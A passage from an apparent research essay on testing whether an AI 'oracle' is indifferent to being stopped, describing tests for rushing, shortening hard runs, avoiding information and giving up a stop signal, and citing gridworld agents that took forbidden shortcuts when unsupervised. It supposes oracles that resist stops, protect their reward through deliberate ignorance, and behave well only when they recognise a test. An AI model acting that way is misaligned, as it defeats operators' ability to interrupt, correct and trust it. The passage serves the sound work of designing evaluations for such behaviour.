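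A model may also hurry because it takes the announcement as a request for speed. Wu and colleagues found that merely telling models to hurry made some abandon their reasoning. In a control condition, testers could announce the same risk but add that the operator wants a careful answer, however long it takes. If the model no longer hurries, it had probably misread the announcement.

The second test makes interruption depend on difficulty. In one condition, a monitor halts every run that reaches ten minutes, and a careful run on a hard question takes slightly less than that. In the other, the same number of runs are halted, but a random draw before each run decides which ones. Designers then compare how long the oracle spends on hard questions in each condition. An uncompensated oracle would finish well before the limit in the first condition. An oracle whose training excluded stopped runs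 might reach the limit when its method fails.

The designers can use the same test to check for deliberate ignorance. They put a difficulty rating in a file that the oracle may open at any time, and announce that most stops will happen on questions rated hard. If the oracle opens the file later than it does when stops are random, it may be protecting a reward that depends on its not knowing the rating.

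The third test checks whether the oracle will give up the stop signal for a small gain in accuracy. The oracle can choose a method that is one percentage point more accurate but never receives the signal. For comparison, it is also offered a method with the same gain that still receives the signal. The signal should be a dummy inside a sealed test environment, so that the operator keeps real control throughout. Raising the gain in steps shows how large it must be before the oracle gives up the signal.

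| Change | Uncompensated oracle | Compensated oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Announced risk rises from 5 to 25 per cent | Rushes | No change |
| Monitor halts long runs | Shortens hard runs | No change, if the payment follows what it has learned |
| One extra point of accuracy without the stop signal | Accepts | Accepts |

Compensation alone should lead the oracle to accept the offer, so acceptance is consistent with the compensation working. But it also means that something else must protect the stop signal. If the oracle declines, some other part of its training must be giving the signal a value.

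Designers also need to know that their tests can detect a problem. They could train a second oracle in the same way, except that every stopped run scores zero, and give it the same tests. If it also passes, the tests are too weak to show whether the original is indifferent.

### What a pass would show

On questions like those in the test, an oracle that passes the first two tests doesn't visibly adjust its work to the chance of being stopped. It may be indifferent, or it may not have taken in the announcement. Asking it afterwards how likely a stop was would help distinguish the two. A pass also doesn't show that compensation caused the behavior unless the twin trained without compensation fails.

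A test of ordinary size can miss rare behaviour. If 300 runs contain no attempt to influence the operator, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the oracle would make about 10,000 attempts over a million questions. Leike and colleagues say that their own test environments can reveal a problem but cannot prove its absence.

Running more tests does not help if the oracle can tell when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, but resists a stop in 20 per cent of the runs it treats as real. It would then resist in 2 per cent of tests and 20 per cent of runs in ordinary use.

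Leike and colleagues built a simple version of this problem. Their agent could take a shortcut that was punished only in the half of runs where a supervisor was present. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. These agents could see directly whether they were being supervised, whereas a language model has to infer it from cues such as an artificial-looking question or an unusually detailed warning about a stop.

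Designers can make it harder for the oracle to recognize a test by testing during ordinary use. Operators and users already stop answers for trivial reasons, such as a mistyped question. Designers could randomly choose which ordinary runs carry a higher announced risk of being stopped, then compare the answers as before. The oracle would see the same kinds of question and the same kind of stop whether or not anyone was measuring its response. Designers cannot test the offer to lose the stop signal during ordinary use, because the signal would be real.
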